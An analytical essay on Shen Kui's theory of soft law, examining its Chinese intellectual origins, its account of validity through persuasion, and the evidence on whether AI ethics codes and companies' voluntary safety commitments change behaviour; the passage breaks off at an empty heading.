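# Shen Kui's theory of soft law and its use in governing AI and online platforms

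## What is soft law, and how did it enter Chinese legal thought?

Soft law consists of rules that aim to guide conduct in general but carry no enforceable legal sanction. It includes ethics codes, official guidelines, industry pacts and many technical standards. Hard law consists of rules the state can compel people to follow, such as statutes and binding regulations. The police can fine a driver who breaks hard law by running a red light, but a bus passenger who ignores a city's civility pact and keeps his seat while an old woman stands faces disapproval at worst.

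Shen Kui (沈岿) is a professor at Peking University Law School who works mainly on administrative law, the law that governs what officials may do. He has also headed the Soft Law Society of the China Behavior Law Association, according to ChinaFile's *Shen Kui* (2020). He defended the concept of soft law in a 2014 article, then wrote on its use in risk communication in 2015 and on its validity and persuasiveness in 2022. Shen (2023), in *自治、国家强制与软法* (Autonomy, State Coercion, and Soft Law), redrew its boundaries, and Shen (2024), in *论软法的实施机制* (On the Implementation Mechanisms of Soft Law), examined how people come to follow it, using AI ethics norms as his case. Throughout this work, he both builds on and argues with the school of soft-law scholars that Luo Haocai (罗豪才) led at the same university.

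### The orthodox definition of law

The definition of law that Chinese lawyers learned made "soft law" a contradiction in terms, so Luo Haocai's school had to start with the word "law". *软法* (Soft Law), a survey by the graduate student Luo Pengxing (2008), quotes the definition from Sun Guohua's 1982 textbook. This Marxist definition holds that law embodies the will of the ruling class, a will determined by the material conditions of life. Law is a system of norms that the state makes or recognises, and whose implementation it guarantees through its coercive power. Luo Pengxing draws three tests from the definition: the norm must come from the state, be backed by state coercion, and apply generally. The orthodox theory treated coercion as the fundamental mark of law.

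The members of a trade association write its charter, the police do not enforce it, and it binds nobody outside the association. The charter may still shape how a whole industry behaves, but a lawyer who accepts the textbook definition of law has to classify it as custom, morals or internal management and leave it for others to study. (Shen later questioned whether state coercion is really absent from such charters.) Luo Pengxing remarks that the phrase "soft law" sounded heretical against this background.

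Sun also described law as a union of reason (理) and force (力), as Ma (2017) recalls in *“软法”定义* (Defining "Soft Law"). But under the textbook definition, reason without force did not make law, and reformers challenged this point. Jiang Ming'an, an administrative lawyer, proposed keeping the idea of rules with external binding force but dropping the requirement that they come from the state. Under his proposal, any human community could make, negotiate or recognise them.

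According to Luo Pengxing, Chinese scholars most widely accepted Francis Snyder's definition of soft law as rules of conduct that in principle have no legally binding force but do have practical effects. Because this definition requires practical effects, a code that nobody follows would not be soft law, and a scholar who adopts the definition should explain how people come to follow a code that nobody can enforce.

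### From international law to public governance

The term "soft law" entered Chinese legal thought from international law, and Li Zerui, an early Chinese reader, distrusted it. In the 1983 paper *略论国际经济软法与建立国际经济新秩序的斗争* (On International Economic Soft Law and the Struggle for a New International Economic Order), Li described soft law as the resolutions, recommendations and declarations of international bodies that have no power to legislate. Their drafters use wording such as "should" and "as far as possible", keep the content vague, and often leave the substantive rules to later national statutes. A state that ignores such a text breaks no law and faces only pressure, mainly from public opinion.

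Li thought that soft law's lack of binding force favored the powerful. Developing countries at the United Nations pressed for a binding code on multinational companies, while industrial states insisted on a voluntary one. In 1976 the OECD, the industrial states' own organization, issued a voluntary code before the UN had produced one. Li advised poorer countries to study soft law so that they could avoid making more of it, and could use it against the states that invented it when doing so served their interests.

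Li did not think soft law useless, though. One of his cases concerns Badger, an American company that closed its Belgian subsidiary and denied that it owed anything towards the workers' severance pay. An OECD committee interpreted the 1976 code to mean that a parent company sometimes has a moral duty for its subsidiary's debts. Badger, the unions and the Belgian government then negotiated. They cut the unions' claim from 220 million Belgian francs to 120 million, of which Badger paid 25 million. This was a modest success for a code without sanctions, because Badger paid money it had denied owing. Li also saw that soft rules could become hard law when a state writes them into its statutes or when repeated use turns them into international custom.

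Luo Haocai brought the idea to China some two decades later. Wang (2020), in *公共治理视野下的软法工具* (Soft Law Tools in the Context of Public Governance), credits him with leading the Chinese study of soft law as a form of norm alongside hard law. Luo was well placed to do this, having been vice president of Peking University, vice president of the Supreme People's Court and a vice chair of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the state's main advisory body.

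His group's frame was "public governance", in which the state shares public tasks with associations, firms and citizens. In a 2005 article, Luo and Song Gongde, a scholar of administrative law, set out three models of running public affairs. Under state management, only the state gives orders. Public management adds self-governing bodies as managers, but orders still run one way. Public governance opens the process to wide participation, and influence runs in both directions. Luo and Song held that public governance was displacing the other two models. Where this happens, much of the rule-making takes place outside the legislature, and bargaining and consent partly replace command. A theory of law that recognises only state-backed commands then leaves out much of how public life is run.

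In a 2006 article, Luo and Song defined hard law as norms that depend on state coercion to be implemented, and soft law as norms that may lack a complete structure of legal effect and need no state coercion, but can still produce results in society. Luo and Bi (2006), in *通过软法的治理* (Governance through the Soft Law), surveyed the foreign literature for Chinese readers, including criticisms of soft law and replies to them, and asked how administrative law should respond. According to Luo Pengxing, one advantage of soft law in that survey is that parties who disagree sharply can settle what they do agree on and leave the question of binding force for later. Li had described something similar in 1983, when he saw developing countries put off with promises, but Luo's school had different bargaining parties and a more hopeful case in mind.

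Jiang's list of soft law included the charters of trade associations and universities, village pacts, the rules of bodies such as the World Trade Organization and Greenpeace, and the internal rules of political parties, including the governing party. It also included clauses in statutes that impose no liability for a breach, which he called soft law inside hard law. Luo and Song described a mixture of soft and hard law as the basic way China solves public problems, and they did not want soft law to replace statutes.

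### *Soft Law Is Also Law* (2009)

Luo and Song stated the theory most fully in their 2009 book 软法亦法 (*Soft Law Is Also Law*), which Shen ranks as the major work of Chinese soft-law scholarship. They challenged the formula that state coercion guarantees the implementation of law. In Shen's summary, implementation means turning a rule's validity (that people ought to follow it) into effectiveness (the degree to which they do). Luo and Song accepted that implementation cannot do without state coercion, but denied that the two are necessarily connected. Presumably they meant that a legal order needs some coercion, even though any particular act of obedience may have nothing to do with it.

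Luo and Song supported the denial with six reasons why people obey rules, of which only fear of state coercion requires hard law. Suppose a rule tells restaurants to list allergens on the menu. An owner may comply because every other restaurant does (habit), because she thinks the rule is right (approval), or because she wants a reward that comes with it, such as a quality mark (incentive). She may also fear bad press (social pressure), pressure from her trade association (organisational pressure) or an inspector's fine (state coercion).

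They used the six reasons to derive four modes of implementation: voluntary obedience, habitual obedience, obedience under social coercion and obedience under state coercion. The modes fit the reasons a little loosely, because "voluntary" here means obedience out of approval, which leaves no obvious place for the owner who wants the quality mark. The resulting definition of law covers both hard and soft law, and replaces the textbook's state coercion with "public coercion" and "self-discipline". In Ma's summary of the book, state coercion remains a required feature only of hard law. Soft law then includes the hortatory and incentive clauses of statutes, the non-coercive norms of state organs, the self-disciplinary rules of political organisations and the self-governing rules of social communities.

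The six reasons show that people do not obey law only out of fear, and that a rule can work without coercion. But motives alone do not settle whether such a rule should count as law. The orthodox definition does not require that people obey out of fear. "Guarantee" can mean that coercion is available for the few who refuse, so a tax code is still hard law in a town where everybody pays gladly.

Luo had a practical reason for treating soft law as law. In a 2010 preface, which Wang quotes, he warned that soft law can be bad law and must therefore stay under the constitution, keep within the limits that hard law sets, and respect basic rights. A village pact or a party rule can hurt people, and if lawyers treat it as a kind of law, they can hold it to legal standards. This seems the better of the two arguments, since it does not depend on why anyone obeys.

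 Even someone who goes along with the textbook on what law is can accept that village pacts need legal scrutiny.

The drawback is that a concept this broad risks distinguishing very little. Ma applies it to imperial China and finds soft law in Confucian ritual, clan rules and the winter drinking ceremony at which county officials gathered villagers to hear their duties and the statutes read aloud. The concept also covers party discipline and the World Trade Organization. Zhang, in *軟法與常態化的國家治理* (Soft Law and the Normalized State Governance), credits Luo with bringing soft law to China but complains that the usual definitions confuse the validity of a norm with its binding force.

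### What Shen took from Luo, and what he found missing

Shen was Luo's doctoral student, according to a University of Pennsylvania announcement of an event in Luo's memory. He received his doctorate in 1998 and published a book the next year on the "balance theory" of administrative law, which is associated with Luo and holds that the law should balance official power and citizens' rights. Luo's regular collaborators on soft law were Song and Bi Honghai rather than Shen. Luo and Bi edited *The Challenges of Soft Law*, a 2011 volume that includes Witteveen and van Klink's *Why is soft law really law?* Shen was the sole author of his soft-law articles from 2014 to 2024. Luo died in February 2018, and the application of soft law to AI ethics norms is Shen's own work.

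Shen kept the school's conviction that rules without state coercion deserve a lawyer's attention, and he used the six reasons as a starting point. In 2024 he examined which of them could take a new soft rule from proposal to general observance. He excluded fear of state coercion because it belongs to hard law, and habit because it presupposes that many people already follow the rule, which is the effect to be explained. Approval is a real but weak motive, because someone who willingly obeys a soft rule does not avoid a penalty by doing so, as she would with a statute, and may bear costs that her competitors escape. The remaining reasons are incentive, social pressure and organisational pressure.

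Shen found the 2009 book's treatment of these three thin. Luo and Song had discussed them in theory, as features of all legal norms, and gave few examples from the practice of soft law. The book does seem to contain plenty of other data. Hein's brochure for *Soft Law Governance*, the 2013 English volume that appears to be its translation, advertises nearly fifty tables and figures, many of them on the ratio of soft to hard norms in fields such as market oversight and public finance. But these ratios don't measure how many people follow the soft norms.

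Shen's deeper complaint is that Luo and Song never set out to ask how soft law in particular comes to have effect. They were revising the definition of law, and for that purpose it was enough to show that obedience has several sources. As a result, they gave no clear answer on whether incentive and the two kinds of pressure cover all, or even most, of the ways soft law can take effect.

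## Why does Shen think a rule without sanctions can bind, and where does soft law end?

Luo and Song had asked why people obey rules in practice. In his 2022 article *论软法的有效性与说服力* (On the Validity and Persuasiveness of Soft Law), Shen also asks why anyone ought to follow a rule that nobody will enforce. For example, an engineer who finds an AI ethics code inconvenient can fairly ask why she should follow it.

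### Validity through persuasion

Shen restated the argument at the start of his 2024 article on AI ethics norms. He argues that soft law gets its validity, meaning that people ought to follow it, from its persuasive force (说服约束力, literally "persuasive binding force"). It gives people reasons they can accept and does not compel them.

Shen considers a soft rule valid if it meets two conditions. It must not conflict with hard law or its principles and spirit. It must also roughly match what society, within a certain range, understands and expects of a better "public good" (公共善).

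Suppose an association of hospitals publishes a guideline that a doctor should check every AI-generated diagnosis before the patient hears it. No statute forbids this, and doctors and patients broadly want it. The guideline therefore meets Shen's conditions and is valid on the day it appears, even if no hospital follows it yet. A guideline that hospitals should sell patients' records to advertisers would fail the first condition wherever privacy law forbids the sale, however many hospitals signed it. A guideline that doctors should write their notes in green ink breaks no law but fails the second condition, because nobody sees any good in it.

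Valid soft rules still differ in how persuasive they are. Shen attributes this to the authority of the maker, how far people accept the public good in question, and how much consultation and exchange went into making the rule. If a national medical association adopts the guideline after a year of hearings, hospitals have more reason to comply than if the same text came from a start-up's marketing department.

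Shen separates validity from effectiveness, but his usage of "soft law", like Snyder's definition, assumes some practical effect. He finds it hard to imagine calling a rule soft law if it has neither practical effect nor the character of hard law. So he writes of a "proposed" soft law that may later become soft law in the true sense. This normally takes time, except in the rare case where a rule only describes what everybody already does. On a strict reading, the hospital guideline would be valid before it was soft law. But Shen doesn't apply the definition strictly, since he calls AI ethics codes soft law while their effect is still in dispute.

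*Why does Soft Law have any Power anyway?* (2016) offers network effects as another explanation, besides persuasion, of why people follow soft law. A standard becomes more useful to each user as more people adopt it, which draws in still more users. A hospital, for example, may choose a format for medical records simply because neighbouring hospitals use it. This explains effectiveness well, and probably better than persuasion does for many technical standards. It does not explain why anyone ought to follow the standard, because a bad format can spread in the same way as a good one. Shen's conditions at least allow someone to call a popular standard a bad rule.

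Unlike Shen, *Persuasive rather than ‘binding’ EU soft law?* (2022) treats persuasion as a means to compliance and looks for it in the documents themselves. It proposes that drafters attend to the content, design and soundness of their arguments, and to whatever else makes an argument effective. None of Shen's three sources of persuasive force concerns the quality of the written argument, which is a gap in a theory of persuasion, though perhaps an easy one to fill. A code that lists principles without defending them could still score well on authority, acceptance and consultation.

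### Autonomy and coercion held in reserve

In his 2023 article, Shen redrew the boundary of soft law on the premise that it binds by persuasion, so a rule that binds in some other way should fall outside it. The dominant Chinese theory, as he describes it, uses two tests for soft law. The autonomy test includes all norms made by non-state bodies, and the state-coercion test adds the flexible norms within state law, which carry no sanction.

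Together the two tests produce the broad concept of soft law used by Luo's school. Jia (2010), in *我国体育领域“软法”问题研究* (Study of the "Soft Laws" Issue in the Sport Area in China), finds soft law in sports policies, the rules of sports organisations, professional standards and customs. Jia holds that soft law must not conflict with hard law, which is close to Shen's first condition of validity. But Jia's list includes both customs that athletes follow out of politeness and rules that can end an athlete's career.

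Shen criticises the autonomy test on the ground that self-government does not exclude state coercion. Luo's school had credited organisations with a "social coercion" of their own. Shen replies that in a legal order where the state holds the legitimate monopoly on violence, an organisation's power to govern itself includes no power to coerce. If a football association fines a club and the club refuses to pay, the association cannot seize the money itself. It can go to court, and if the court finds that the association had the power to impose the fine, the state will collect the money, which on Shen's account is the only coercion involved.

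Shen points out that state coercion can be indirect, implicit or held in reserve, so the state-coercion test fails if it counts only overt coercion. Many organisations' rules are valid because a higher norm in the legal order authorises them, and state coercion ultimately secures their implementation. The football association's rulebook can have this backing without mentioning courts or police, so the lack of a state penalty in its text doesn't make it soft law.

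Using the restated tests, Shen identifies a core of typical soft law and some rules that fall between soft and hard law and are neither. The football association's fining rule looks like one of these. It isn't backed by direct state sanctions, as a statute is, but it relies on more than persuasion because the association can fine clubs.

This argument could easily exclude too much from soft law. In a country with working courts, almost every private arrangement has some state coercion behind it. A chess club may ask members to keep silent during games, and if a noisy member refuses to leave, the police may eventually remove him. If such remote coercion is enough to disqualify a rule as soft law, little except exhortation will remain. Shen's remark about authorisation suggests a narrower test, under which a rule is excluded only if the legal order gives force to that particular rule, as it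 does when a court upholds the association's fine. The police who remove the chess player are protecting the club's control of its room, and they would also remove a salesman who refused to leave.

Online platforms are a harder case because a platform can expel a seller by closing her account itself, without a court or bailiff. She may lose her living even though no violence occurs. Shen could correctly answer that the state protects the platform's property and upholds its contracts, but the pressure on the seller comes from the platform, and "social coercion" seems a fair name for it. Wang's broader term, "soft law tools", can cover this pressure because it includes sanctions that do not work directly through legal enforcement. Wang asks for particular caution when a sanction affects someone's reputation or qualifications.

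Demin, in *Soft Law Concept in a Globalized World*, places all rules on a continuum according to how binding they are, instead of sorting them into separate classes. This avoids arguments about borderline cases, but it puts persuasion and compulsion on one scale. Shen separates the two. For him, a very persuasive ethics code is still soft law, and a charter rule that courts will enforce is still hard law even if nobody respects it.

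### Four Chinese rules

The 2021 ethical norms for new-generation AI are the easiest case to classify. A national expert committee on AI governance published them on 25 September 2021. They set out six basic requirements, including fairness, privacy and keeping AI controllable, and add provisions on management, research, supply and use. Shen classes them as soft law without arguing for it, following Gary Marchant, Effy Vayena and other scholars who treat AI ethics norms this way. He sets aside the wider relation between the ethics of technology and soft law as a separate question about what soft law is. The norms also meet his own tests for soft law, because although they come from a state-appointed body, they rely on persuasion and have no sanction of their own.

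The 2019 AI industry self-discipline pact is also soft law by Shen's own classification, since he counts such pacts among the forms that AI ethics norms take. China's AI industry alliance published a draft on 31 May 2019, and soon afterwards released the final text and called on companies to sign it. Shen's 2023 argument raises the question of what a signature commits a company to, which he does not pursue in his 2024 article. The pact is typical soft law if signing only declares an intention, but it would move towards the middle ground between soft and hard law if it created obligations that a court would enforce.

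Whether a recommended national standard is soft law has to be inferred from Shen's tests. Such a standard is a technical specification that the state publishes and companies may choose to adopt. A company that ignores it breaks no rule, so on its own the standard looks like typical soft law with an authoritative maker. But a buyer may write it into a contract, or a regulator may use it to decide whether a company met a vague statutory duty of safety. State coercion then backs the same text. Shen similarly says that ethics norms are, in a certain sense, no longer purely soft when courts or agencies use them to interpret and apply hard law. One standard can therefore be soft law for one company and something firmer for its competitor, so it is not very useful to ask whether standards in general are soft law.

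Platform rules that a statute requires need the most care to classify, and here too the classification is an inference. Suppose a statute obliges an online marketplace to publish rules on how sellers join, how they leave and how the marketplace settles disputes. The marketplace's duty to publish is hard law. By Shen's reasoning, the rules themselves are probably neither soft nor hard, because a higher norm calls for them and a court may enforce them between the marketplace and its sellers. Under the autonomy test, they would be soft law because the marketplace writes them. The same document might also ask sellers to answer customers politely and attach no consequence to rudeness, and that clause would be soft law. Each rule has to be classified separately, because one document can contain several kinds.

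### Does Shen confuse validity with binding force?

In 2016, before Shen's article on validity, Zhang Yan complained that Chinese definitions confuse validity with binding force. The confusion is easy to make in Chinese because a common word for legal validity, 效力, contains the character for force, and many lawyers have defined validity as a force. Zhang Genda (1998), in *论法律效力* (On Legal Validity), quotes a representative definition, under which validity is the sum of the forces, guaranteed by state coercion, that enable people to exercise their rights and constrain them to perform their duties. Soft law has no validity under that definition. Anyone who wants to argue that it does must either find a substitute for coercion or stop defining validity as a force.

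Shen appears to look for a substitute for coercion, writing that the validity of soft law lies in its persuasive binding force. Taken literally, this equates validity with persuasive force, just as the view Zhang Yan objects to equates it with coercive force. But persuasive force comes in degrees, so a code from an obscure institute would be less valid than an identical code from a famous one. That would be odd, because lawyers don't normally speak of one statute as more valid than another.

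Shen's text can also be read more charitably. On this reading, the two conditions determine whether people ought to follow a rule at all. Authority, acceptance and consultation then determine how much weight the rule should have when weighed against cost or convenience. This keeps validity and force separate, although Shen's wording does not make the distinction clear.

In *What is legal validity?*, Hage draws three distinctions from European legal theory that show what kind of validity Shen can still claim for soft law. A rule has source validity if a competent body made it by the proper procedure. It has binding force, in Hage's technical sense, if it exists and produces legal consequences when someone applies it. It is efficacious if the people concerned, including officials, accept those consequences. The 2021 ethical norms may well have source validity, but by themselves they produce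 few or no legal consequences, and whether developers accept them needs investigation.

Shen's validity differs from all three of these because it depends on what a rule asks and on whether a community would think it good, which brings it close to a moral notion. He therefore avoids confusing validity with legal binding force, but he still has to explain what the rule itself adds. If it is good for doctors to check an AI system's diagnoses, hospitals had a reason to arrange this before any association published a guideline. The association's expertise could add another reason, as could giving the hospitals a say in the drafting. But Shen thinks authority and consultation only strengthen a rule that is already valid. By his two conditions, a sensible code drafted in secret by a body with no standing would also be valid. Requiring something like Hage's source validity as a third condition would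 solve this problem, but it would exclude some of the informal codes that soft-law scholars most want to study.

Zhang Yan's second complaint is that the usual definitions fail to separate the regularity of law (常规性) from its coerciveness. Zhang sees soft law as essentially a matter of regularity. On this view, norms are always changing, and a regular practice continues as an old norm gives way to a new one. For example, companies might routinely label AI-made images while people still disagree about whether they must. Shen partly agrees, saying that a rule without any effect hardly deserves to be called soft law, but he denies that regular practice determines what people ought to do.

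### Who decides what the public good is?

Shen's second condition refers to what society expects, so a rule-maker cannot make its code valid by declaring that the code serves the public. In practice, though, it is usually the rule-maker who has to find out what society expects.

When a state body makes soft law, it can have some of Shen's sources of persuasive force and lack others. A ministry has plenty of authority even if it consulted nobody. A developer may follow its guideline because she finds the reasons good or because she is thinking about her next licence application, and an observer will have trouble telling which. The condition that soft law must not conflict with hard law offers limited protection, because the state also writes the hard law, but it does prevent a ministry's guideline from overriding a statute or the basic rights that Luo wanted soft law to respect.

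Jiang and Chen (2025), in *国际组织软法创制的机理、正当性及变革进路* (on how international organisations make soft law and what could justify it), argue that these organisations often rely too heavily on formal democracy, and that their soft law loses substantive legitimacy as a result. They also argue that politics increasingly dominates agenda-setting and rule-making. They propose a procedure that is democratic in substance. A national committee could face the same criticism if it followed every step of its procedure but heard only from people who already agreed.

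A dominant company raises a different problem. The community that has to accept a platform's code is presumably its users, and many of them may have nowhere else to go. Their staying shows that they tolerate the code, but not that they accept its idea of the public good.

Evidence in Shen's 2024 article suggests that this difficulty already affects AI. He reports a survey of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that no principle appeared in all of them and that richer regions shaped the discussion. He also cites a study by Daniel Greene and two colleagues of the Partnership on AI, an alliance led by technology companies. They found that the alliance treats the public as people to be educated and surveyed by scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs. Shen concludes that experts must build ethics into the design of AI systems. By his own standards, the finding also counts against the persuasive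 force of the alliance's codes, which depends partly on consultation.

Shen's conditions allow a dissatisfied user or engineer to argue that nobody ought to follow a code because it misjudges what people want. However, she has no forum for that argument. China has procedures for annulling a regulation that conflicts with a statute, but a company's ethics code can misjudge the public good for years without any official having to rule on it.

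## Do AI ethics codes change behaviour, and why does Shen still defend them?

A code can meet both of Shen's conditions of validity and still not change behaviour. In his 2024 article, Shen argues that AI ethics norms come fairly close to this. Governments, companies and associations have put a lot of work into writing them, but behaviour has changed much less than one would hope from that effort. He calls this gap an "effectiveness deficit" (实效赤字).

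### The evidence behind the deficit

Shen's main evidence dates from 2018 to 2020, before the public had chatbots such as ChatGPT. It includes the survey of 84 ethics documents mentioned above, in which Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the contents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, and solidarity in only six. The documents that included transparency differed on what developers should disclose. Companies had issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. The list of issuers includes no Chinese body. Jobin and colleagues compared texts, so we cannot learn from their survey whether anybody followed the documents.

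AlgorithmWatch, a watchdog based in Berlin and Zurich, collected more than 160 AI ethics guidelines. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler 2020) reported that only ten of them had practical enforcement mechanisms. Haas and Gießler complained that Facebook, Google and Twitter did not implement the guidelines of the engineers' association IEEE, although many of their engineers were members. They also wondered whether a guideline that nobody can apply or enforce does more harm than having none. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* lists 167 guidelines, dates from April 2020 and stopped taking submissions in April 2024.

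The figure of ten depends on what counts as a mechanism. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, whose work Shen often cites, identified 634 AI soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, they report that about 30% publicly mention some means of enforcement or implementation. These means include committees, indicators and internal procedures, and a company can announce a committee without giving it any power. But a low count is to be expected of soft law, and neither count measures what Shen wants to know, which is whether people follow it anyway.

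Only one of these studies tested decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and saw a short version of the code. In each of eleven scenarios, participants then chose one of two actions or answered "unsure". The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any scenario, for either students or professionals.

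Shen concludes that ethics norms have no material effect on software development, but the experiment can't show that. In some scenarios, the code had little room to change people's answers. When the choice was between taking company data home and staying late at the office, 32 of the 34 students who had not seen the code chose to stay late. With only about fifty professionals in each group, the experiment would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed one answer in ten. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and the code was about software in general rather than AI. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the reliance on intentions. Shen does not mention these limitations or the several earlier studies they cite from other fields, in which people who had a code made fewer unethical choices.

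Nineteen of the students recognised in one scenario the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, and none of them would have written such software. Students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to write it. Remembering a scandal may influence people more than reading a list of principles, though students who follow the news may differ in other ways too.

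Hagendorff, whose 2020 article *The Ethics of AI Ethics* supplies several of Shen's arguments, asked whether guidelines affect decisions in AI and answered, "No, most often not." Shen thinks the effect is small but well above zero. He points to techniques for using data without exposing personal details, and to standard descriptions of training data that some companies have tried. Privacy law could explain the privacy techniques at least as well as ethics codes do. Shen's most detailed example is Google.

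### Google's AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018 and then began reporting on them every year. Shen argues that these reports expose the company to public criticism, which constrains it to some degree. He admits that no neutral party has fully assessed whether the reports are truthful or how far the work they describe carries out the principles.

He also discusses Project Maven, under which Google's AI helped the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage. Google's employees protested, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Shen reports the view that the protest, not Google's AI principles, caused this decision. The dates support that view. Shen places the announcement of the decision in 2019, but the news story he cites dates from 1 June 2018 and reports that Google would leave the programme after 2019. A letter from US Senator Markey's office dates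 the principles to 7 June 2018, six days after the story. The privacy group EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) says Google developed the principles in response to the same outcry, so the code was itself one result of the employees' pressure.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promises it had made in response to Maven. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025), the old text ruled out AI that was "likely to cause harm" and AI tools for weapons or surveillance. The new text promises "responsible development and deployment", with human oversight and attention to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, presented the new principles in a blog post and wrote that democracies should lead in AI development. The post did not mention the abandoned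 promises, according to Fortune (2025). The post's title, which the senator's letter cites, announces Google's 2024 report on responsible AI.

This weakens Shen's example more than an ordinary breach would. He thought yearly reporting would help hold Google to its principles, but Google changed the principles while presenting a yearly report. A company that writes its own code can also repeal it overnight, and critics then have no rule to accuse it of breaking. Still, the weapons clause stood for more than six and a half years, and a company has little reason to delete a promise that doesn't restrict it. The clause may well have constrained Google until the company wanted work that the clause ruled out.

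### Have companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

More recent studies examine specific promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied eight commitments that sixteen companies made in 2023 and 2024. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met each one. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. On the security of model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model, eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which cannot be right if only five companies scored anything and none scored above two-thirds.)

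A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found insufficient public evidence, and a company may guard its weights well without disclosing how. High scores are also hard to interpret, because a company may have promised what it was already doing. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the next eight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices fitted the commitments better.

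At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three from China, had not published one. This is a fairly good test of whether voluntary promises change behaviour, because the promise was specific and anyone can check whether a company kept it, although some of the twelve that published might have done so anyway.

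Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many companies left decisions open, writing that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development. The grades measure written commitments, so a company with a poor framework could still behave well.

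The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct more broadly and includes three Chinese companies. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- and DeepSeek an F, though the French company Mistral scored lower than all three. None of the Chinese companies had published a safety framework. The grades reflect both the experts' judgment and the priorities of the institute, which aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

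It also found that the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds, which matters more for Shen's theory than the grades do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives a more hopeful account, in which companies are turning principles and voluntary commitments into specific requirements for development, testing and deployment. Both accounts can be true, because a company can write more detailed procedures while making it easier for itself to continue development.

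In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, also signed domestic safety commitments under the industry alliance that had issued the 2019 self-discipline pact. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. According to Zhang and colleagues, five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for abilities such as self-replication but did not publish the results.

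The Future of Life Institute did not include this Chinese pledge among its indicators. Compliance with it would be hard to interpret because, since August 2023, Chinese regulations have required providers of generative AI that can sway public opinion to pass a security assessment before release. A provider that assesses such a model is obeying hard law, whether or not it signed the pledge. The institute's reviewers similarly attributed the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely to China's regulatory environment.

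### Seven causes of the deficit

The first cause Shen lists is the lack of compulsion, which he calls the generally acknowledged root of the problem. Companies choose whether to adopt and follow the codes. But all soft law is voluntary in this way, so this cannot explain why an AI code should do worse than the OECD code that helped the Belgian unions get money from Badger.

Vagueness explains more. Most guidelines treat "AI" as a single thing and leave out the technical details that developers deal with. Two members of Wang's team independently judged 480 company-indicator pairs and disagreed on 117, largely because of ambiguous wording. Engineers working to a deadline are unlikely to do better. Shen adds that the codes are scattered and overlap, which leaves companies unsure what to follow. This probably matters less, because five principles appear in more than half of the documents that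 Jobin and colleagues compared, and a willing company could start with those.

Shen also describes a "compliance paradox", in which developers can follow a norm only after someone has broken it. For example, techniques for protecting privacy grew out of AI research that used huge amounts of data, which platforms, phone apps and sensors had collected by invading people's privacy. Shen concedes that nobody has shown how common this paradox is.

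The strongest of his causes is weak incentive. The potential gains from AI are so large, and speed matters so much in business, that ethical concerns rarely win. A careful company may even lose its market to a careless one. The retreat from promises to pause fits this explanation well, since some companies now make their restraint depend on what competitors do. The White House scores fit it less well. Companies that reward outsiders for reporting security flaws have good reason to advertise the rewards, yet eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on that commitment. Apparently companies also neglect promises that would be easy and useful to keep.

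Jiang Xiaojuan (2025), in *分布式AI治理* (Distributed AI Governance), also blames poor incentives for the slow progress of AI governance, but draws a different lesson. Jiang thinks governments have relied too much on centralised, universal rules based on law, even though regulators understand particular uses of AI less well than the organisations involved. If that is right, more compulsion alone would not cure the deficit, though Jiang would keep compulsion for serious harms.

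Shen takes from Hagendorff the sociological argument that business, science and industry each pursue their own aims and respond only weakly to ethics. The sociologist Ulrich Beck compared ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aeroplane. The argument is too broad, because it would also imply that law has little effect on companies. Niklas Luhmann, whose theory of social systems underlies it, counted law as a separate system too, and law plainly changes what companies do.

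Shen's last cause is fatalism, which he also calls the root cause, without explaining how it relates to the lack of compulsion. Most guidelines present AI as an unstoppable and hugely beneficial force that society can only adapt to. Shen finds this attitude in the Montreal Declaration of 2018 and in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Recent events allow a rough test of this explanation. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and that the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause, but all on condition that their competitors stopped too. People who say this think AI can be stopped but are afraid of stopping alone, which points back to incentives.

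### Five reasons for keeping soft law

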